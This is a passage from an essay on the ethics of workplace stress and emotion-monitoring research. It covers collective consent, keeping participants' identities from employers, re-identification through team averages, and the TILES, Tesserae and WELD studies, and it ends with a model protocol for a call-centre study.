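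An American employer can't safely set up its own staff committee to get a collective decision. Federal law forbids employers to dominate or support an organisation that deals with them over working conditions, and in 1992 the labor board ordered the manufacturer Electromation to disband its employee committees for this reason. A one-off secret ballot run by outside researchers is less likely to break the rule, because nobody negotiates through it. American law also generally protects non-union employees who object to working conditions together, so two colleagues who jointly question a monitoring plan may be safer than one who refuses alone.

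Representatives may not understand the software, but this is easier to fix. Since 2021, German law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, and the employer pays. Elsewhere, a union could refuse to consider the plan without access to an expert. The expert should test the tool on the people it will be used on, since high average accuracy can hide poor results for a few of them.

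Representatives who are too close to management are harder to deal with. Klaus Volkert, who chaired Volkswagen's works council, received nearly €2 million in secret bonuses from the company, and a German court sentenced him to prison in 2008. Most conflicts of interest are much milder. A council member who wants to stay on good terms with the head of HR may approve a wellbeing app because it seems less important than the next round of redundancies. Publishing the agreement to all staff and holding a secret ballot before it takes effect would both help.

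### Should collective approval replace individual consent?

Italian courts have considered the reverse question, whether individual consent can replace collective approval. Under a 1970 law, an employer needs an agreement with union representatives or, failing that, permission from the labour inspectorate before installing equipment that can monitor staff remotely. In 2012 Italy's highest court accepted cameras that the representatives had not approved, because every employee had signed a consent form. The court reversed its position in 2017, holding that the signatures could not replace the agreement because an individual employee is too weak in relation to her employer.

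The 2017 ruling seems right, because collecting more signatures doesn't help if workers signed out of fear. But a union's agreement shows only that people with some power to refuse the terms found them acceptable. It doesn't show that a particular worker is willing to have her feelings measured, and she may have reasons to refuse, such as an illness, that she never told her representatives.

Chowdhary and colleagues draw on scholars who see consent as depending on both a person's own choice and the conditions around her. Workers' representatives are well placed to negotiate those conditions, including what the employer may collect and what happens to someone who refuses. Each worker can then decide whether to take part on those terms.

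For research and optional services, collective approval should come before individual consent, so that workers are asked individually only if the group agrees. Each worker can still decline, and neither her manager nor her representatives should learn that she did. Similarly, under the CIOMS guidelines on research ethics, an institution's permission doesn't replace a participant's own consent.

Asking for individual consent makes less sense when the employer will monitor everyone regardless. If a call centre records all its calls, asking agents to tick a consent box would mislead them into thinking they could refuse. The call centre should instead negotiate the terms with the agents' representatives and tell agents that the recording is compulsory. The monitoring would still have to be lawful without their consent.

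If workers have no representatives, an employer shouldn't treat a lack of organised opposition as approval. Researchers who want to study such a workplace could hold a secret ballot before recruiting anyone, announce the voting rule in advance, and tell the company only whether the study will go ahead.

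## How can a study keep the employer from learning who took part and what they felt?

A company that knows only that a study is going ahead can still find out who joined from a payroll entry, a wristband or a chat in the canteen. It may also be able to work out what one person felt from a team average. A study can avoid most of this if outsiders recruit and pay the participants, people answer on their own phones, and the company receives only a single result for a large group.

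### Three studies of stress and mood at work

Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues, in *Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers*, tried to detect stress in 46 people working from home for a large technology company. For four weeks, software on their work computers analysed the webcam picture once a second and logged typing, meetings and the number of emails. All ten authors listed Microsoft Research as an affiliation. They don't name the participants' employer, but if it was Microsoft, the researchers and participants worked for the same company.

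In the much larger Tesserae project, researchers from nine universities enrolled 757 office workers across the United States for a year (Mattingly, Gregg and colleagues, 2019, *The Tesserae Project*). Participants wore a smartwatch, installed a tracking app, placed Bluetooth beacons at home and at work, and gave the researchers access to their social media.

*TILES-2018, a longitudinal physiologic and behavioral data set of hospital workers* (Mundnich, Booth and colleagues, 2020) describes a ten-week study of 212 staff at a single employer, the University of Southern California's Keck Hospital. They wore a wristband, a shirt or bra with a heart sensor, and a small phone near the collar that measured their voices. Most of the researchers worked for the same university. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded both TILES and Tesserae.

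| Study | Who employed the researchers | What the participants' employer could see | Who withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft, for all ten authors | The paper doesn't specify | 1 of 50, because of software problems |
| Tesserae | Nine universities | The project's main paper doesn't specify | 38 of 757 by a little past halfway |
| TILES | Mostly the university that runs the hospital | No location data, the team told staff | 8 of 212, and the researchers kept their data |

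Few people formally withdrew, but many seem to have gradually stopped taking part. In Tesserae, 82 people supplied less than 60% of the expected data, more than twice the number who had withdrawn. In TILES, use of the wristband fell from 81.5% in the first two weeks to 65.8% in the last two. Flat batteries and forgetfulness probably explain part of this. But taking off a wristband is easier than telling a researcher you want to leave, so a low withdrawal rate is weak evidence that participants were content.

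Money also gave people a reason to stay in the study, since most Tesserae participants could earn up to $750 and $350 of that came only at the end.

### Recruiting away from the employer

If researchers advertise to the public, as Roemmich and colleagues did, no manager has to ask anyone to take part, and employers may never hear of the study. But researchers can't learn from strangers in different workplaces how moods spread through a team or whether one company's new shift pattern helps. Differences between the participants' jobs can also hide smaller effects.

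Tesserae recruited people from many employers, partly through workplace emails and message boards and partly through newspaper advertisements. Four researchers spent ten working days on one corporate campus and enrolled 163 people, some of whom walked in, presumably in view of their colleagues. Other participants enrolled more privately by video call, often from home. But they supplied less complete data than those who enrolled in person, and 37 people received equipment and never joined.

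Including many employers in a study also doesn't guarantee a large group from each one. *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being* (Robles-Granda, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes models built with data from 554 of the participants. Of these, 217 worked for one consultancy but only 21 for a local software company. A finding about the software company's staff would concern just those 21 people, and their boss might know who they were.

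A union can reach colleagues at one company without going through their managers, though it may miss non-members and may hope for a particular result. *Evolution of Global Health and Psychosocial Factors among Hospital Workers* describes a joint approach at a French teaching hospital, where unions, managers and the occupational health service agreed to survey all 7,299 staff, and 1,657 answered. Since 77% didn't answer, many staff evidently felt able to ignore the survey, but the researchers can't assume that those who answered were typical.

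TILES relied more on the hospital's authority. Hospital leaders emailed employees about the study, and the researchers spoke at staff meetings and set up tables in the cafeteria. One of the lead researchers also texted people who had shown interest but hadn't finished signing up. Of 365 eligible people, 153 never finished, so it was possible not to join. But an email from a hospital leader creates the same pressure that an outside recruiter is supposed to remove, and anyone in the cafeteria could see who stopped at the tables.

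### Consent, payment and storage through outsiders

An outside body can ask for consent without telling the employer who gave it. Italy's workers' compensation authority was well placed to do this when it sent a questionnaire on work-related stress to 6,687 staff at two public hospitals. According to *Demand–Resource Profiles and Job Satisfaction in the Healthcare Sector*, staff gave their consent on the questionnaire's first page. An outside body has less opportunity to follow up with people who don't reply, so the sample may be smaller.

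Payment should also bypass the employer, because a bonus on a payslip identifies a participant. In Tesserae, the companies' requirements affected how the researchers paid people, and staff at one company got tickets for weekly $250 prize draws instead of direct payments. They supplied less data, although Mattingly and colleagues note that the companies also differed in other ways.

TILES had an outside firm, Evidation Health, keep participants' names on a separate server and pass only coded data to the other researchers. TILES's *Privacy Policy Overview* doesn't list hospital management among the groups with access. It does list IARPA and its parent agency, which can access "all of your study information", although it limits access to the server with names to Evidation's technical staff. Nurses might object to an intelligence agency seeing their heart rate almost as much as they would to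 their manager seeing it.

*Lessons Learned* (L'Hommedieu, L'Hommedieu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the hospital's employees feared a boss would use the location data to ask, "What were you doing here at this time?" The researchers replied that management would not receive the data. But the paper lists the human resources department of the university's own medical system among its affiliations. That would make the promise harder to believe, though it doesn't suggest that anyone leaked data.

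Separate storage makes it harder to fix problems during a study. The TILES team flagged 32 participants for help after looking at data from the heart-sensing garments, and found that some had stopped wearing them because of chafing or rashes. If researchers don't know whose data they have, the outside body has to contact participants for them.

Researchers can also reveal who joined a study when they ask the employer for records. In *TILES-2019*, Yau, Girault and colleagues (2022) studied 57 medical residents in an intensive care unit and obtained their job evaluations. Asking a hospital for the evaluations of 57 named people would tell it who took part. Researchers could hide this by requesting everyone's evaluations, but they would then be collecting records on people who never agreed. They should probably do without these records unless the study is about job performance.

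### Processing on the worker's own device

A phone or laptop can turn a recording into numbers and then delete the recording, so nobody can watch or listen to it later. The software in the Microsoft study did this with video and stored no frames in the cloud. The collar phones in TILES kept measurements such as pitch and loudness, but not the audio.

However, the numbers still leave the device, and people can learn more from them than intended. Mundnich and colleagues left some voice measurements out of the data they released because someone might be able to reconstruct speech from them. A safer design would calculate a daily stress score on the phone and send only that.

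Discarding recordings also means that nobody can check the software's labels against them. If the software mistakes a hoarse voice for an angry one, the researchers can't listen to the recording and correct the label.

Who controls the device also matters. The Microsoft study ran on work computers, where an employer can often see which programs are running. When the researchers asked participants about storing stress data, the typical answer was "somewhat comfortable" for their own computer and neutral for the cloud, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The participants' own phones would have been a better place for the data than either.

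### Asking people how they feel

The simplest way to avoid capturing feelings that a worker didn't mean to share is to ask her how she feels. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people a few times a day to report their feelings at that moment. *WELD* suggests also asking for consent at every prompt, as an alternative to filming people for months. A worker who usually answers could then decline on a day when she gets bad news.

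Asking participants questions may be nearly as informative as filming them. Morshed and colleagues compared how well different kinds of data predicted the stress people reported during the day. They used the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Participants' answers about their sleep scored 72%, while their facial movements scored 68%. For stress over a whole day, facial movements did slightly better than the answers about sleep.

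Combining all the data raised the score for momentary stress to 78%, but only when the software had been trained on the same person's answers. For people whose answers weren't in the training data, it scored 46%, slightly worse than random guessing at 48%. It needed 15 working days of a person's answers to reach 68%. An employer therefore can't buy stress-detection software like this to avoid asking employees questions, because the employer has to ask hundreds of questions before the software works.

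The main drawback of asking people how they feel is that they skip prompts, and they may skip more when they are stressed. Suppose an agent gets 100 prompts, 40 of them at stressful moments. If she answers half of those and 90% of the rest, the researchers receive 20 stressed answers and 54 calm ones, and will think she was stressed 27% of the time instead of 40%. Careless answers are another problem. TILES participants started between 73% and 79% of their daily surveys, but answered faster as the weeks went on, which the researchers thought might reflect practice, carelessness or both.

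Payment can turn a choice at each survey prompt into an obligation. TILES gave participants points for completed surveys, converted the points into gift cards and showed people their ranking. In Tesserae, participants on direct payment had to supply at least 80% of the data for each period to be paid for it. Skipping a few questions on bad days could leave someone at 79% for the last six months, and they would lose $350. Researchers who want consent at each prompt should pay the same for "not now" as for an answer, even though they will get fewer answers for the same money.

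A credible separation from the employer can also improve employees' answers. L'Hommedieu and colleagues note that employees tend to hide behaviour they think is inappropriate, and more so at work because they often believe the employer can see what they write.

### Why a team average can give someone away

Even if an employer looks only at averages, as employers often promise to do, a manager can work out the score of someone who leaves a team by subtraction, as with the worker who had her score deleted. Suppose a five-person team has an average wellbeing score of 0.40, where 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best, and the four who stay average 0.50 over the same period. The leaver's score was 5 × 0.40 − 4 × 0.50 = 0, so her old manager now knows that she had the lowest possible wellbeing score.

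If the second average covers a later month, he can only estimate her score, because the others' moods may have changed. If each of their scores had improved by 0.05, her true score would have been 0.20.

A minimum group size helps a little. If the software never reports on fewer than five people, it will withhold the second average when a team of five shrinks to four. But when a team of six shrinks to five, both averages meet the minimum, and the employer can again use subtraction to work out the missing person's score. Raising the minimum to 20 leaves the same problem when a group of 21 loses one person. A better rule would also block any pair of reports whose groups differ by only a few people.

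Rules that set a minimum group size can prevent small teams from seeing their own results. *Designing an Interactive Visualization System for Monitoring Participant Compliance* (2020) describes a study that planned to follow 70 teams of three to five people with wearables and daily questions. With a minimum of ten, none of those teams could see its own result. Even a large group doesn't protect people when they all feel the same. If 20 people average 0 on a scale that starts at 0, the manager knows that each of them scored 0.

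Adding random noise to each average makes the subtraction much less reliable. Suppose the software adds a separate random error, with a standard deviation of 0.05, to each average in the five-person example. The manager multiplies one error by five and the other by four, so his estimate of the leaver's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(5² + 4²), or about 0.32. He can't tell whether she was miserable or only a bit below average, but the team's average is still roughly right.

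But the employer can reduce the effect of the noise by asking repeatedly. If he requests the same two averages 50 times and gets fresh noise each time, he can average the answers and cut his error to about 0.045. The software should therefore reuse the same noise for the same question and limit how many different questions he can ask. Differential privacy, the formal version of this method, limits how much all the reports together can reveal about any one person. The drawback is that the noise may hide a real change of 0.05 in the team's mood.

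### Limits that someone can enforce

Technical measures can fail, and data are often kept after a study ends. *Extracting Digital Biomarkers for Unobtrusive Stress State Screening from Multimodal Wearable Data* (2023) used Tesserae's records to develop stress screening about five years after people enrolled. IARPA offers curated datasets from the programme behind Tesserae and TILES to government partners as well as researchers. TILES researchers told participants that the study would keep their information for at least three years and perhaps indefinitely.

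Tesserae now has fairly strict rules on reuse. Applicants must work for a non-profit organisation, submit a proposal and sign an agreement that binds them until they destroy or return the data. In December 2025, Tesserae added to its *Data Sharing* page that nobody may use large language models on the data, because participants never consented to such tools. This is a good precedent, because most people who signed in 2018 could not have imagined what a chatbot might infer from a year of their data, and the project didn't assume their consent covered it.

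The most important rule for workplace data is a ban on using the readings to hire, pay, promote, discipline or dismiss anyone. Both the employer and the researchers have to sign it. The ban still depends on someone noticing a breach, so an outside auditor should check the access logs. The auditor should also try to identify people using what a manager would know, such as holidays and start dates. Each kind of data needs its own deletion date, and someone other than the researchers should confirm the deletion.

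Penalties should be large enough to matter even if most breaches go unnoticed. If workers have a 10% chance of discovering that their employer looked at their answers, a $5,000 penalty costs the employer $500 per worker on average. That matches what the office worker in the earlier examples thought her privacy was worth. The contract should make the penalty payable to the worker and let her claim it herself, since a university may not want to sue a company it hopes to work with again.

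### WELD's access committee

The September 2026 version of *WELD*, which covers 49 people, up from 38, shows how detailed rules can still leave the employer mostly free. Its data agreement bans using the data to make decisions about a person's employment, try to identify people or train surveillance software. A committee reviews researchers' applications. Its members are the paper's author, the company's data-protection officer and one academic from an unconnected institution.

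The committee has some strengths. Applicants need ethics approval, the committee can limit a release to the data a project requires, and it promises to publish how many applications it refuses and why. A data-protection officer's job is to protect personal data, so she may well be stricter than the author.

But the author benefits when other researchers use his dataset, the officer works for the company that filmed its staff, and nobody on the committee represents the people in the data. The paper gives no voting rule. If a majority decides, the author and the officer can outvote the only outsider.

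The bigger problem is that the committee controls only what outside researchers receive. The company made the recordings and had told staff that it could use the data for internal management. The paper mentions no penalty for breaking the agreement. It also explains how to use employees' first 30 days of facial readings to predict who will leave. These predictions were barely better than chance once the author allowed for how long people had stayed, but an employer might prefer to cite his more impressive first result.

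An independent auditor would probably have questioned the privacy test too. The author reports "k-anonymity" of at least 8, which normally means that at least eight people share every combination of identifying details. But he counts the pseudonym, the code that replaces a person's name, as one of those details. Since each pseudonym belongs to one person, his groups seem to contain eight or more records of the same person, which doesn't conceal who that person is. Someone in HR could probably identify many of the 49 by comparing the first and last dates under each pseudonym with the dates staff joined and left.

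The deletion schedule protects employees' recordings better than their emotion results. The company deletes video after 30 days and face images after 90. Individual emotion readings, which the software takes at most once every ten seconds, can remain for five years after the project ends, and hourly averages remain permanently. The paper describes those averages as public in one place and as restricted to approved researchers in another.

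A more independent committee might have five members, with two chosen by the workers, two from outside institutions and one from the research team. The company could give evidence but not vote. The committee should also be able to stop data collection, because the camera has already recorded the workers by the time the committee reviews an application for access.

### A protocol for 200 call-centre workers

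Suppose a university wants to know whether longer breaks between calls reduce stress among a company's 200 call-centre agents. It could run the study like this.

1. **Decide what to measure.** The researchers choose to ask agents how they feel, since they don't need emotion recognition to answer the question. The company agrees in writing not to start, extend or keep any monitoring because of the study.
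2. **Get approval.** The agents' representatives agree to the plan, or the agents approve it in a secret ballot. An ethics committee then reviews it, and the five-member access committee starts work before anyone collects data.
3. **Change the breaks for everyone.** The company gives 100 randomly chosen agents longer breaks and leaves the other 100 on the old schedule, whether or not they join. It therefore never needs a list of participants.
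4. **Invite people privately.** An outside body prints 200 sealed letters, each with a different random code, and shuffles them. Every agent gets one, and nobody records who got which. An agent who wants to join enters her code on her own phone at home, which proves that she works there without giving her name. Managers don't mention the study.
5. **Ask, and accept "not now".** For four weeks, her phone prompts her three times per working day, twice during breaks and once after her shift. Each prompt has equally large buttons for answering and for skipping.
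6. **Pay for taking part.** The outside body sends a $30 electronic gift card to her phone each week, however many prompts she skips. If she leaves early, she keeps what she has received.
7. **Keep the answers outside the company.** The outside body stores them under her code, without her name, team or exact answering times. The researchers analyse them on its computers and can't download individual records.
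8. **Let people change their minds.** After the last prompt, the app explains the study and its results so far for the whole group. Participants then have 30 days to delete their answers using their code, before the researchers start the final analysis.
9. **Report once.** The company and the agents receive the same report on the same day. It compares the two break schedules and contains no results for teams, and no figures at all if either group has fewer than 30 participants.
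10. **Delete.** The outside body destroys the individual answers a year after publication, and an auditor confirms it. The contract entitles each agent to $5,000 if the company tries to find out who took part or uses anyone's answers.

The study doesn't use software to infer emotions, so the European and Californian bans on emotion recognition don't apply, although data-protection law still does. It also needs no sensors, which cost the TILES study about $1,140 per participant.

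The protocol makes the study somewhat less precise. If 90 agents join, 45 on each schedule, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the groups. That is a fairly large effect, so the study could easily miss a smaller benefit. The researchers also can't link stress to sales figures or sick leave, or study how moods spread within a team.

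Some risks remain. A supervisor might see someone answering a prompt during a break, or a colleague might mention who joined. An agent who distrusts the company may still report that she feels fine when she doesn't. Someone who loses both her phone and her letter can't withdraw. Nobody can contact a person whose answer suggests serious distress, so the app can only show everyone a helpline number. A court could order the outside body to hand over the answers, or a hacker could steal them.

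The result could hurt people who never joined the study. If the study finds no clear benefit, perhaps only because it was too small, the company may take the longer breaks away from all 100 agents who had them. The researchers could ask the company to promise to keep the breaks whatever the result, but it might then not agree to the study.
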